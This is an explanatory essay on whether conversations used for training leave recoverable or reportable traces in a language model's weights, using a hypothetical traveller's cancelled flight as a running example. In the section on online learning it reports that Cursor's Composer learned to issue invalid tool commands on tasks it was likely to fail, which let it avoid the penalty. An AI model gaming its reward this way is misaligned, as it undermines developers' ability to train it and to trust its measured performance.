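# Traces of past interactions in model weights, and whether a model can remember by them

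## How a past interaction can reach a model's weights

Companies that run chatbots often train later versions of a model on records of its conversations with people. This training changes the model's weights, and the change can remain after every stored copy of a conversation is gone. Experiments are needed to determine what information the change holds about any one conversation, whether an investigator can extract it, and whether the model can report it when asked. Whether such a report would count as remembering is a question for the philosophy of memory.

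A large language model takes in text and computes how likely each possible token (a word or word fragment) is to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are a very large set of numbers that start out random and that training adjusts. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a model completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's early predictions are close to random, and training shifts the weights slightly, over millions of sentences, until words such as "right" and "around" become probable.

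Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data, such as sample dialogues or replies that human raters preferred. It can change all the model's weights, or it can leave them fixed and train an adapter, which is a small set of added weights. In the usual method, LoRA, the added weights are the product of two thin matrices. When a developer repeats this training on recent interactions during deployment, each round is called an online update.

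Ordinary use does not change a model's weights. The user's message, the company's standing instructions and whatever else the product adds make up the prompt, which must fit within the context window, the most text the model can process at once. To produce a reply, the program runs the prompt through the weights without changing them, computing temporary intermediate numbers called activations. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, notes that telling a model during a chat that it did well does not affect its weights.

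Developers have reasons to keep a model's weights static. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, argues in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that people trust a system with static weights because what worked yesterday should work today, whereas a continuously learning model could behave differently for different users. New training can also destroy old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

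### Context, stored notes and changed weights

An earlier conversation can affect a later answer by three routes. The simplest is the context. If Ana mentioned a flight ten messages ago and the product still includes those messages in the prompt, the model can use them. Products also bring earlier, separate chats into the context. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, replies from its assistant, Gemini, draw on the last 24 hours of chat even when the user has turned off saved activity.

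Another route is to store information outside the weights, in what engineers call external memory. The product keeps logs, user profiles or notes there and adds them to the prompt when they seem useful. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes systems that turn conversations into short facts or episodes, merge duplicates, resolve conflicts, retrieve what fits the current question and discard what is out of date. However complex the system, the model receives the stored fact as text in its prompt, as it would if the user had typed it again.

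The remaining route is through the weights. A developer trains the model on the old conversation, which changes its weights, and the model then answers differently even when the prompt and the external store contain nothing about the conversation.

Only this last route raises the questions about traces. When a fact arrives through context or storage, an engineer can print the prompt, point to the line that carries the fact, delete it and watch the answer change. Nothing comparable exists for weights. Han and colleagues rate stored text as offering the strongest support for tracing where a memory came from and for deleting it, and memory inside the model as the weakest. (Their category of "parametric memory" also takes in activations and temporary caches. A session cache that merely speeds up the processing of a prompt belongs with the context route, since it leaves the weights alone.)

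Two popular beliefs, both discussed in Lin's *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), confuse the routes. The first is that a chatbot learns from every chat and comes to know its user, which mistakes stored notes, or text still in the context, for learning. The second is that a chatbot is "stateless" and keeps nothing, which takes a true statement about the weights during use and applies it to the whole product, including its storage. Lin suggests asking where a given product keeps information and how it reuses it. That seems right, but timing also matters. The weights are fixed while Ana is chatting, so the version of the model she talks to learns nothing from her. The log of her chat may go into training later, a possibility that Lin's own diagram of these systems allows for, and a later version might learn from it.

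### Ana's cancelled flight

Suppose Ana tells an assistant in March that her airline has cancelled her flight to Lisbon and she has to be there by Friday. The assistant suggests a train to Madrid and a flight from there. In October she opens a new chat and asks whether it remembers what happened to her trip. The model's weights can contain the answer only if a series of events all took place, and any one of them might not have.

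The company must first log the conversation in a form that it is allowed to train on. If Ana had used a temporary chat, opted out of training or written from her employer's business account, her conversation would normally not be used for training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* lists all three as excluded, unless the business customer has opted in. Next, a person or program has to select the conversation. Google, for example, sends only a subset of Gemini chats to human reviewers. A chat that isn't selected for training stays in the log and doesn't change the model.

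The next step, rewriting, is the easiest to overlook. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before outside reviewers see them, and the reviewers suggest better responses, which Google uses to improve later answers. Tom's Guide's *Humans may be reading your ChatGPT prompts* cites a 404 Media investigation which found that, at OpenAI, an automated filter tries to remove identifying details before contractors summarise what the user wanted and score four possible replies from 1 to 7. The filter can miss some details. Ana's conversation may enter training as an anonymous request from a stranded traveller, paired with a reply she never received. The mentions of Lisbon and the train to Madrid may have been removed. Even if a model could recite this training example perfectly, it would be describing an exchange that never took place in that form.

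The training step must change the weights in a way that bears on the flight, but Ana's example shares that step with many others that may swamp its effect. The company must also release the retrained model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that engineers at Cursor, which makes a code editor, test each retrained model for significant regressions before deploying it. If a version fails, its traces can be discarded with it. The company also keeps training between March and October, and later updates may overwrite the effect of Ana's example. Or the company may replace the model with a successor trained from scratch, which her conversation can affect only if it was in the successor's data too.

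Last, the question has to prompt the model to produce the content. The same weights serve every user, and nothing in a new prompt identifies Ana as the traveller from March. If the model could tell her about the flight from its weights alone, it might tell a stranger as well. OpenAI trains its models to avoid answering requests for private information about individuals, so a model could have the fact in its weights and still decline to give it.

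A correct reply would not show that it came from a trace of the March conversation in the model's weights. The product may have saved a note in March and placed it in the October prompt. The model may also have guessed, since asking what "happened" to a trip suggests that something went wrong, and cancelled flights are common. A sincere-sounding account of the past that does not come from a trace of the event is a confabulation, even if it happens to be accurate.

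### Trace, recoverable trace, reportable trace

To describe Ana's case, we need three terms, each stronger than the last. Her conversation, in whatever form it entered training, is *e*, and all the other training data is *D*. Her conversation left a **trace** if training on *D* and *e* together gives different weights from training on *D* alone, with the same starting weights and random choices. This definition requires only that the conversation caused a difference in the weights, not that the difference resembles the conversation or that anyone could find it.

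A trace is **recoverable** if a person with suitable tools can infer something about the event from it. A trace is **reportable** if the model itself can state its content when asked, with nothing about the event in the prompt.

An interaction can leave a trace in a model's weights that nobody can recover. Ana's example changes a great many weights very slightly, but a large batch of other examples changes the same weights, and no available method can separate the effect of her example from theirs.

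It may be possible to recover a trace that the model cannot report. Suppose an investigator has two models, one trained with Ana's conversation and one without, and measures how probable each finds the sentence "the airline cancelled my flight to Lisbon". If the first model rates it clearly higher, the investigator has learned something about the training data. Yet when Ana types her question in October, the assistant may only tell her politely that it has no record of her trip, because she needs the model to find the words that the investigator supplied. But if a model can report the event because of the trace, the trace can also be recovered, since asking the model is one way to recover it.

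Recovery also comes in degrees. An investigator might establish that the training data included stranded travellers, that one of them was going to Lisbon, or exactly what Ana wrote. OpenAI states that its models do not retain copies of the sentences they train on. Lin notes, however, that language models can reproduce snippets of their training text, especially boilerplate and famous passages. Ana's message is neither, so it is less likely to be reproduced. Even if OpenAI's statement is true, it rules out only stored copies, and a shift in probabilities that favours Lisbon would still be a trace.

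### What providers do with conversations

Training on user conversations is now normal for consumer chatbots. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the May 2025 privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Some kept the data indefinitely. It is doubtful that Anthropic belonged in that count, because Engadget's September 2026 guide, *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, dates its use of consumer chats for training only from August 2025. That month, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that users of its free and paid personal plans would have to choose whether to allow this use. Anthropic keeps the data of users who allow it for five years and other users' data for 30 days.

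The settings in 2026 are as follows. For Copilot, Grok and Meta AI they rest on Engadget's account, not on the companies' own documents.

| Assistant | Use of consumer chats for training | What the user can do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, unless the user opts out | Opt out for new conversations, or use Temporary Chat | OpenAI |
| Claude | Depends on a choice made at sign-up or in a pop-up window | Change the setting; delete a chat to keep it out of future training | Anthropic |
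| Gemini | Yes, while the Keep Activity setting is on | Turn the setting off, or use temporary chats | Google |
| Copilot | Text on by default, voice off by default | Change either setting | Engadget |
| Grok | Yes by default, along with public posts on X | Turn off data sharing | Engadget |
| Meta AI | Yes | No opt-out in the United States; an objection form in the UK and EU | Engadget |

For most of this, the evidence that users consented is weak, because training is on by default and they must find the setting to switch it off. In Europe, Google's legal basis for improving models with text chats is its "legitimate interests", and it relies on consent only for particular features and for the use of voice and live recordings. OpenAI also cites legitimate interests for the personal information in its training data. Business customers get different terms. According to the privacy pages for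 Workspace, Google's office suite, Google does not use Workspace content to train models outside a customer's own domain without permission.

Opting out does not keep every conversation out of training either. It covers only future conversations, as Engadget points out. A ChatGPT user who has opted out and then clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply may send the entire conversation into training, according to OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ*. With Gemini, feedback can include the last 24 hours of chats. Deleting a Gemini chat that a reviewer has already seen does not remove the reviewed copy, which Google keeps for up to three years. So Ana can find out whether her conversation was eligible for training, but it is harder to learn whether it was used. King and colleagues found that the policies often lack essential information about what developers do.

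For most assistants, any effect of a conversation on the weights takes a long time. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, observes that most providers train on fixed datasets or the work of paid labellers, and release a new model every few months. Cursor is an exception. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of Jain's scheme, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for making no suggestion. The expected reward for a suggestion is therefore positive only if the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Training adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely, and the company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next step. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous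 one, and users accepted its suggestions 28 per cent more often.

By March 2026 Cursor was doing something similar with Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Each cycle gathers billions of tokens of user interactions, turns them into reward signals, adjusts all the weights and can release a new version after about five hours. Jackson and colleagues report that their pipeline at first threw away examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer then learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided the penalty. Past interactions had changed the weights and given Composer a habit learned from many sessions. The engineers needed large batches to make any progress, so any single programmer's session contributes little to each update. They report no test of whether Composer could describe an individual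 session.

Other firms want to use the method in other industries. Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026) reports that Trajectory, a start-up, periodically retrains openly available models on the failures of its clients' products. One client, Decagon, builds customer-service assistants and supplies the cases in which the assistant had to hand over to a human, which could easily include a traveller's conversation about a cancelled flight.

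People disagree about how far this will spread. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel complains that the large laboratories are wasting their most valuable data by failing to learn from deployment. He also describes the opposing bet, that context windows will grow large enough to hold half a year of experience on the job. A product built that way could keep Ana's whole history as text without changing the weights.

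## What a training update writes into the weights

If Ana's conversation is used in training, it produces a long series of small corrections to the model's predictions. Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers, each of which multiplies a list of numbers x by a weight matrix W and passes on the result, y = Wx. When the training program reaches the words "the airline cancelled my flight to", x is the model's internal summary of the text up to that point, and y helps determine the probabilities for the next token.

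Suppose the next token in the training text is "Lisbon". The program computes a loss, which is larger when the model gave the correct token a lower probability. It then works backwards through the layers and computes an error vector g for each one, which measures how much the loss would change if each number in the layer's output y rose slightly. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) shows that at the model's final output, the entry for the correct token is its predicted probability minus 1, and the entry for every other token is its predicted probability. If the model gave "Lisbon" 10 per cent and "London" 30 per cent, the entries are −0.9 and 0.3. Training moves the output in the opposite direction to the error, so "Lisbon" becomes more probable and "London" less. If the model had already given "Lisbon" 99 per cent, the entry would have been −0.01 and the step would have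 changed very little. The same message can therefore leave almost no trace in a model that already predicts it well, but a strong one in a model that doesn't.

The change to W follows from y = Wx. Raising the weight in row i and column j by a small amount raises the i-th output by xⱼ times that amount, and so raises the loss by gᵢxⱼ times that amount. The table of all these products is the outer product g xᵀ. Gradient descent, the basic training method, subtracts this table from W after scaling it by a small number η, the learning rate. Summed over the tokens in the training text, the update is

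ΔW = −η Σ g xᵀ

When a new input x′ later reaches the layer, the update shifts the output by

ΔW x′ = −η Σ (x · x′) g

The dot product x · x′ measures how closely the new input, x′, aligns with the old one, x. The layer applies the old correction in full when the two point the same way and not at all when they are at right angles. The update stores an association between a cue (x) and a correction (−ηg).

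That is much less than a record of an event, because the formula has no term for who was speaking, when, or whether the conversation happened. If Ana's message includes the word "March", that word produces a cue and a correction, as any other token does. The same words from an invented traveller would produce the same update.

Katz and colleagues showed part of this by translating gradients into words from the model's vocabulary. They edited a model with a single prompt so that it would complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". They describe what happens in the pairs of matrices that make up much of each transformer block. The update to the first matrix records the cue by adding or subtracting copies of the inputs it received, which in this example translated to "team". The update to the second records the correction by moving its output towards the new target, "Paris". They call this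 "imprint and shift".

### Two events in one matrix

A layer with two inputs and two outputs can show what happens when events overlap. Let the learning rate η be 0.1, and let the first event have the cue x = (1, 0) and the error g = (0.5, −0.5). The update is a matrix with rows (−0.05, 0) and (0.05, 0). If the same cue appears again, the update shifts the output by (−0.05, 0.05).

A second event has the cue (0.8, 0.6) and the error (−0.5, 0.5). Its cue is similar to the first, with a dot product of 0.8, and its error is the opposite of the first. Training adds the second update, with rows (0.04, 0.03) and (−0.04, −0.03), to the first.

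| Later cue | Shift due to the first event | Shift due to the second | Shift after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (−0.05, 0.05) | (0.04, −0.04) | (−0.01, 0.01) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.04, 0.04) | (0.05, −0.05) | (0.01, −0.01) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.03, −0.03) | (0.03, −0.03) |

Only a fifth of the original shift remains for each cue. The combined matrix has rows (−0.01, 0.03) and (0.01, −0.03). Both events have left a trace, because leaving out either would give a different matrix, but the matrix does not contain them separately. A single event with the cue (0.2, −0.6) and the error (0.5, −0.5) would have produced the same matrix. No such event took place, but an investigator who had only the matrix could not rule it out.

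Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, write the weights of a trained linear layer as the starting weights plus one outer product for every input it received in training. They prove that the layer gives the same outputs as a system that keeps the starting weights and the full list of cues and corrections, and compares each new input with every entry. The mathematics goes back to the 1960s. They remark that nothing is forgotten in the second system and that the only limit is retrieval. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, extend this point to the layers themselves, saying that they retain information about all their training inputs, though access to it may be lost, perhaps temporarily.

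The proof shows that the two systems behave alike, but they store different things. The list holds every event separately and grows with training, while the matrix stays the same size and holds only the sum. Elsewhere in the paper, Irie and colleagues describe training as lossy compression into a matrix of fixed size, and note that the decomposition into cues and corrections is not unique. "Nothing is forgotten" is true of the list, but it would be true of the model only if someone had kept the list, which for a large model would mean logging the inputs to every layer throughout training. A sum is also the same whatever order its terms are added in, which matters for whether a trace can show when an event happened.

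### Batches, optimisers and adapters

Developers rarely train on one conversation at a time. They compute a gradient for each example in a batch, usually average the gradients, and update the weights once. In a batch of 1,000 examples of similar length, Ana's supplies about a thousandth of the average. If many other travellers' messages have similar cues and point to different cities, much of the correction towards "Lisbon" cancels out, as in the small example. Corrections that the examples share, such as those towards replying politely to someone stranded, add up.

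Over many steps, the events also affect one another. The worked example treated the second error as given, but in real training the program computes it with weights that the first step changed. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) illustrates this with a simple network of several linear layers, where the second step's update to one matrix contains another matrix that the first step has already changed. In that example, the extra terms these interactions add are small during fine-tuning, when the model's errors are already small, and large during pretraining. The sum of outer products may therefore be a fair approximation for a short fine-tune, although each error still depends on the earlier steps.

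The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, also affects what an event writes into the weights. With momentum, the program moves the weights by a running total of recent gradients, so an event keeps changing the weights for several steps after its own. *Nested Learning* (2025) treats this running total as a second memory, one that stores gradients. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also rescales each weight's update, so that every weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, however large its gradient. If Adam took its first step on the second event alone, all four entries would change by the same amount, as if the cue had been (1, 1) instead of (0.8, 0.6).

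An adapter restricts what the update can record about the cue. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, write the output of an adapted layer as W₀x + BAx, where W₀ is the original matrix and A and B are the adapter's two thin ones. A reduces the input to r numbers, often a few dozen where the original had thousands, and B turns those into a change in the output. B starts at zero, so the first step changes only B, and it pairs the correction with Ax, the reduced cue. Two inputs that A maps to the same r numbers are the same cue as far as that step is concerned. With r = 1, each cue shrinks to a single number. Adapters have an advantage for anyone studying traces, however: everything that the training changed is in A and B. (How much text they can hold is a matter of storage limits.)

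### What one gradient gives away

A single gradient can contain a lot of information about the training data, before averaging and further training blur it. The evidence comes from federated learning, in which participants such as hospitals or phones train a shared model by sending gradients to a central server, keeping their own data local to protect privacy. According to the survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu and colleagues showed in 2019 that someone who sees the gradients can reconstruct training data, and by 2021 an attack on language models recovered up to half of the original tokens on average.

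*DAGER* (2024) recovered batches of up to eight sentences or film reviews almost word for word from gradients of GPT-2, a small language model. An earlier attack recovered 73 per cent of the words from single sentences in one of the same datasets, and 9 per cent from batches of eight. *DAGER* also recovered a 512-token passage from a European human rights case without an error. The researchers assumed that the attacker knows the model's weights and sees the gradient, but has no other information about the text.

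The method works because each token's input leaves its own direction in the gradient, as the outer products suggest, and very few wrong guesses fit those directions. It stops working when the number of tokens in the batch approaches the width of the layer, because the inputs then fill every available direction and any guess fits. On film reviews, the method recovered 98 per cent of the words from GPT-2, which is 768 numbers wide, in batches of 32, but only 3 per cent in batches of 64. For a version of Llama 2 that is 4,096 wide, it still recovered more than 97 per cent in batches of 128. The paper describes the decline as gradual, but these figures make it look sudden.

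Averaging first removes the ability to tell which inputs were included. Cursor's training cycles gather billions of tokens, so they are far past the point where this happens unless the batches for individual steps are tiny. But this limit applies to only one method of recovery, and it doesn't prove that nothing about an individual text remains in the average.

Text can still be recoverable after a few steps of training. *DAGER* also tested a client that trains for several rounds and shares only the total change in the weights. After ten passes over 16 reviews, in batches of four, it recovered 95 per cent of the words. A learning rate five times higher reduced that to 84 per cent. With adapters of rank 256, it again recovered about 95 per cent. These training runs are tiny, much closer to a single gradient than to a company's fine-tune.

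From the weights before and after a longer fine-tune, researchers have so far found substitutes that push the weights in a similar direction, rather than the training data itself. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) took models fine-tuned for three passes over 10,000 examples and searched public text for documents whose gradients pointed from the old weights towards the new ones. A news classifier trained on 1,000 of those documents reached 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 65 per cent for randomly picked documents and 88 per cent for the real data. In a second experiment, on web pages, the chosen documents were also much better training material than random ones, but their content was barely closer to that of the real training data, at a measured distance of 1.329 against 1.331. In Ana's case, a substitute might be another traveller's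 complaint, involving a different airline and city.

### Corrections from words and corrections from rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a given text, and each token it learns to predict has its own error signal. When developers fine-tune on conversations, they often train the model to predict only the assistant's reply. Ana's message then serves as context for predicting the reply, and the model is trained to predict "Lisbon" only if the reply repeats it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reply, and a single reward for the whole reply determines whether training makes that reply more or less probable.

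Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates that supervised learning provides around one bit of information per token for typical data, while the common policy-gradient form of reinforcement learning provides about one bit per episode (one attempt at a task), however long the episode is. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates about three bits per token for supervised learning, based on the approximate size of GPT-4 and its training data. *LoRA Without Regret* also reports a reinforcement learning experiment with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each, which provided at most 320,000 bits, assuming one bit per attempt. The smallest possible adapter for the model, with rank 1 and three million parameters, learned as well as full fine-tuning did.

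A policy-gradient update multiplies the gradient that would make the episode's own tokens more probable by the advantage, a single number for how much better the reward was than expected. Given the model and its history, the token gradient does not depend on the reward function, so the update can carry information about the reward function only through the advantage. If the advantage can take only B different values, it carries at most log₂ B bits. Cursor's Tab model, with its three possible rewards, could learn at most about 1.6 bits per suggestion about what programmers want.

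An episode can leave more than one bit of itself in the weights, because the bound applies only to information about the *reward*. In the update, the reward multiplies a sum of outer products over the episode's tokens and sets only its sign and size. The experiments in *DAGER* support this, though they involve no reinforcement learning. Most of them used a task that labeled each text only as positive or negative, which is one bit, and the gradient still determined the text almost completely. A rewarded conversation could leave a trace just as detailed, at least before averaging.

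An interaction may also leave no trace in the weights. A common technique is to sample several replies to the same request and calculate each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that reply's reward. If all the replies earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and so is the basic update for that request.

Later tests mostly examine how much capacity a model needs to learn from rewards. A blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, reports that in 60 small training runs on memorising a random number, a learner shown the answer needed few episodes, while one told only "right" or "wrong" needed more as the range of possible numbers grew. This matched the prediction, but the task is so simple that the prediction could hardly have failed. *TinyLoRA*, from Meta's FAIR laboratory, is more striking. According to a summary by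 DAIR.AI's academy, a model with seven billion parameters reached 91 per cent on a test of school mathematics after reinforcement learning that adjusted just 13 numbers. The summary attributes this to reinforcement learning making *more* information-dense updates than supervised learning, which seems to contradict Thinking Machines Lab's claim. Both can be true if a reward carries few bits, nearly all of them about what the task requires, while most of the bits in a text are about its wording.

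Even at 32 bits each, 13 numbers hold only 416 bits, too few to store more than a small fragment of the training episodes' wording. Thinking Machines Lab points out that pretraining had already improved the mathematics of the Qwen2.5 family, to which this model belongs, so the 13 numbers may mainly have activated an ability it already had. A model can learn from a conversation without storing it, even when the raw gradient contains it.

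### Weights that change while the model reads

Using a model doesn't ordinarily change its weights, but in some experimental designs it does. In test-time training, a small part of the network keeps learning while the model reads its prompt. Researchers call the weights in this part fast weights and the rest, which stay fixed during use, slow weights.

What the fast weights store has a familiar form. For each token the slow weights produce a key k and a value v, and the fast weights, a matrix M in the simplest case, learn to return v when given k. *ATLAS* (2025) describes the version that minimises the squared error. After folding constants into the learning rate and adding a factor α for gradual forgetting, one step is

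M ← αM − η (Mk − v) kᵀ

The key k is the cue and Mk − v is the error, so each token again adds an outer product. If M already returns the right value v, the error is zero and the token adds nothing.

The best-known design is Titans, which Behrouz and colleagues introduced in 2024. It combines attention over a limited stretch of text with a neural memory that the model updates as it reads, most strongly where the input is surprising. *Decision Titan* (2026) lists a forgetting gate and momentum among the changes Titans made to earlier test-time training. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the original results were hard to reproduce because the paper came without code and left several design choices open.

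Its successors vary the memory's structure and how often it updates. In models of 150 million parameters, *TNT* (2025) combines one global memory, which processes text in chunks of 2,048 tokens, with local memories that use chunks as small as eight tokens. *Titan-Llama* (2026) adds a memory of this kind to an existing language model with frozen weights and fills the memory while the model processes the prompt. In *ParaTTT* (2026), the memory is a small multi-layer network, and each token determines how fast each layer learns and how much of the old content decays.

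Suppose Ana's assistant worked this way. As it read her first message, the association between her trip and Lisbon would enter the fast weights and could still influence a reply after the message had dropped out of the context window. This would be a trace, but only in the fast weights, and the decay factor would weaken it. At α = 0.99, about 37 per cent of a contribution remains after 100 further tokens, and less than 0.01 per cent after 1,000.

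A reset erases the trace completely. The fast weights are a running state for one text, and the program usually returns them to the same starting values before the next text. Every number in the model is then what it would have been if Ana had never written, so no tool can recover the trace from the weights. Her conversation can affect a later session only through a saved note or later training of the slow weights, unless an operator saves the fast weights and loads them when she returns. The trace would then survive in a file that belongs to her session alone, unlike a trace in the weights that all users share.

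Some researchers want to connect the two kinds of weight. *Nested Learning* describes a model as a set of learning processes that update at different speeds, which would allow slower parts to retain what the faster ones have learned. If those slower parts were not reset, an interaction could leave a lasting trace in them without a separate training run. *Memoir* (2026), a later design with several tiers of memory, includes a slow tier for retaining information this way, but its experiment did not measure forgetting over long periods, so it could not show that the tier works.

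## How much of a conversation the weights keep

The gradient from a single conversation can contain nearly every word of it, yet the finished model may be unable to repeat any of them. The weights may keep the exact words, the gist, or only a habit, meaning a change in the model's behavior that carries no content from the conversation. After training on Ana's chat, a model might continue her message word for word. It might instead be able to state, in other words, that a traveller lost her flight to Lisbon. Or it might suggest trains more readily to anyone who is stranded, without revealing anything about her trip.

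To test whether a model has kept a text's exact words, an investigator gives it the opening, lets it continue by greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable next token) and compares the result with the original. The investigator also needs to run the test on a model trained without the text, because a model can produce the right words without having memorized them. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has seen the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" with its 31-digit answer, but may get it right because it can do arithmetic.

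To test for gist, an investigator asks about the content in words that the training text did not use. The investigator also asks about things the text never mentioned, because a model that answers yes to every question has not shown that it kept the gist. To test for a habit, the investigator presents new cases, such as a traveller stranded in Oslo, and counts how often each model suggests a train. If the count has changed but the model can neither continue Ana's message nor answer questions about it, there is evidence only of a habit.

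Xu and colleagues take the distinction between exact words and gist from fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account in which people store the two independently. They also show that a model can recall examples without learning the rule behind them. They trained adapters on 500 worked examples of 3x + 5y + 7. With ordinary fine-tuning at rank 16, the model answered correctly for every tested pair of numbers from its training data, but for only 41 per cent of new pairs.

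### The Parametric Memory Law

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues measured how well adapters of different sizes store exact text. They used two models with about 8 billion weights each, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. They trained some adapters to memorise a long document with anywhere from 0% to 100% of its tokens replaced by random ones. They trained others to memorise a phone book of names and numbers, a test that *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also uses.

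The loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. L is the average loss over the text, and ΔL is the amount by which training the adapter lowers it. The researchers found that

ΔL = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b

Here r is the adapter's rank, ℓ is the length of the text in tokens, and C, α, β and b are constants fitted to the results for a given model and type of text. Since C, α and β are positive, the average loss per token falls more with a larger adapter and less with a longer text. If an adapter could reduce the total loss by only a fixed amount, doubling the length would halve the reduction per token, which corresponds to β = 1 and b = 0.

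The researchers found this form by plotting ΔL against rank and length on logarithmic scales, where the points fell close to straight lines. The formula accounts for more than 98 per cent of the variation in ΔL for each kind of text. For each model, a single set of constants fits all the mixtures of real and random tokens almost as well.

The fit leaves out every run that ended with an average loss of 0.69 or less. The researchers treat these runs as saturated, and a power law could not continue there for long because the loss cannot fall below zero. An average loss above 0.69 means that at least one token has a probability below about one half, so the law describes adapters whose recall is not yet assured. It does not predict when recall will succeed, and it is untested on models of other sizes.

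### Why one weak token can ruin a recitation

0.69 is approximately −ln 0.5. If the correct token has a probability above 0.5, all the other tokens together have less than 0.5, so greedy decoding must choose the correct one. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a token with a probability of 0.4 is still chosen if the next most likely token has 0.3. Xu and colleagues call the threshold a "deterministic phase transition", which overstates how sharp it is.

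A low average loss can hide a token that the model gets wrong. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, and the model gives 199 of them a probability of 0.99 and the other one 0.01. The average loss is only 0.033, the same as if every token had a probability of about 0.97. Greedy decoding still goes wrong at the weak token, and the model then continues from its own mistake. It always received the correct preceding tokens during training, so it wasn't trained to recover. If it writes "London" where Ana's transcript has "Lisbon", it may go on to describe a different trip.

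Xu and colleagues found many runs in which the average loss was close to zero but the model reproduced almost none of the text. Low-probability tokens alone cannot explain this, because with an average loss of 0.07, at most about a tenth of the tokens can have a probability below 0.5. Most of the wrong tokens must therefore result from earlier errors. In random text, the position of the first token whose probability stayed below 0.5 correlated strongly with the position where the recitation first failed (rank correlation 0.908). A single position accounted for 28 per cent of the failures.

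Raising the rank did not help the model learn these tokens, but changing the training did. Applying the loss only to tokens still below the threshold let a rank-128 adapter on Qwen3 reproduce all of a random text, compared with 40 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. The adapter had enough capacity, but much of the ordinary training had gone into tokens that the model already predicted well.

The guarantee does not apply to chatbots that pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. If each token in a 20-token passage had a probability of 0.9, such a chatbot would reproduce the whole passage only 12 per cent of the time.

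### How many bits the weights can hold

Other researchers have estimated how much information a model can store in total. They use the fact that a compression program using the model can encode a text in about −log₂ p bits, where p is now the probability of the whole text. A text the model has stored takes fewer bits.

Morris and colleagues trained small models from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a set of 2,048. No sequence helps to predict another, so a model that has stored nothing needs 11 bits to encode each token, or 704 per sequence, and any reduction below that must come from stored information. As the researchers added sequences, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

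Estimates vary with what the model has to store and which weights can change. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares this figure with an earlier one by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who used invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapts the method to random labels, and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applies it to adapters.

| Source of the estimate | What the weights store | Bits per trained parameter |
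|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences, in a whole model | About 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, as cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* | Invented facts, in a whole model | About 2 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels, in a whole model | About 0.78 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random sequences, in an adapter on a small frozen model | 2.0 to 3.4 |

These figures estimate a model's total capacity, which the random-data tests measure by training the model at length on data it can only memorize. They do not show how much of a particular conversation a model keeps. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data. If their figure holds at that size, the model can store about 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per training token. That would average about one bit for a 500-token chat.

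An adapter has far more room for the data it is trained on. Tan and colleagues calculate that a rank-16 adapter on a model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 10 megabytes, which is enough for several thousand short chats if each compresses to a kilobyte or two. So if a fine-tuned model fails to recall Ana's conversation, lack of space is unlikely to be the reason.

Their measurements also complicate the Parametric Memory Law. Before training, one of their models needed an average of 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence, while uniform guessing needs 704. An adapter could save the 364-bit difference on each sequence just by learning that the tokens are random, without storing any of the sequences. Some of the loss reduction that Xu and colleagues measured on random text may likewise come from learning what kind of text to expect.

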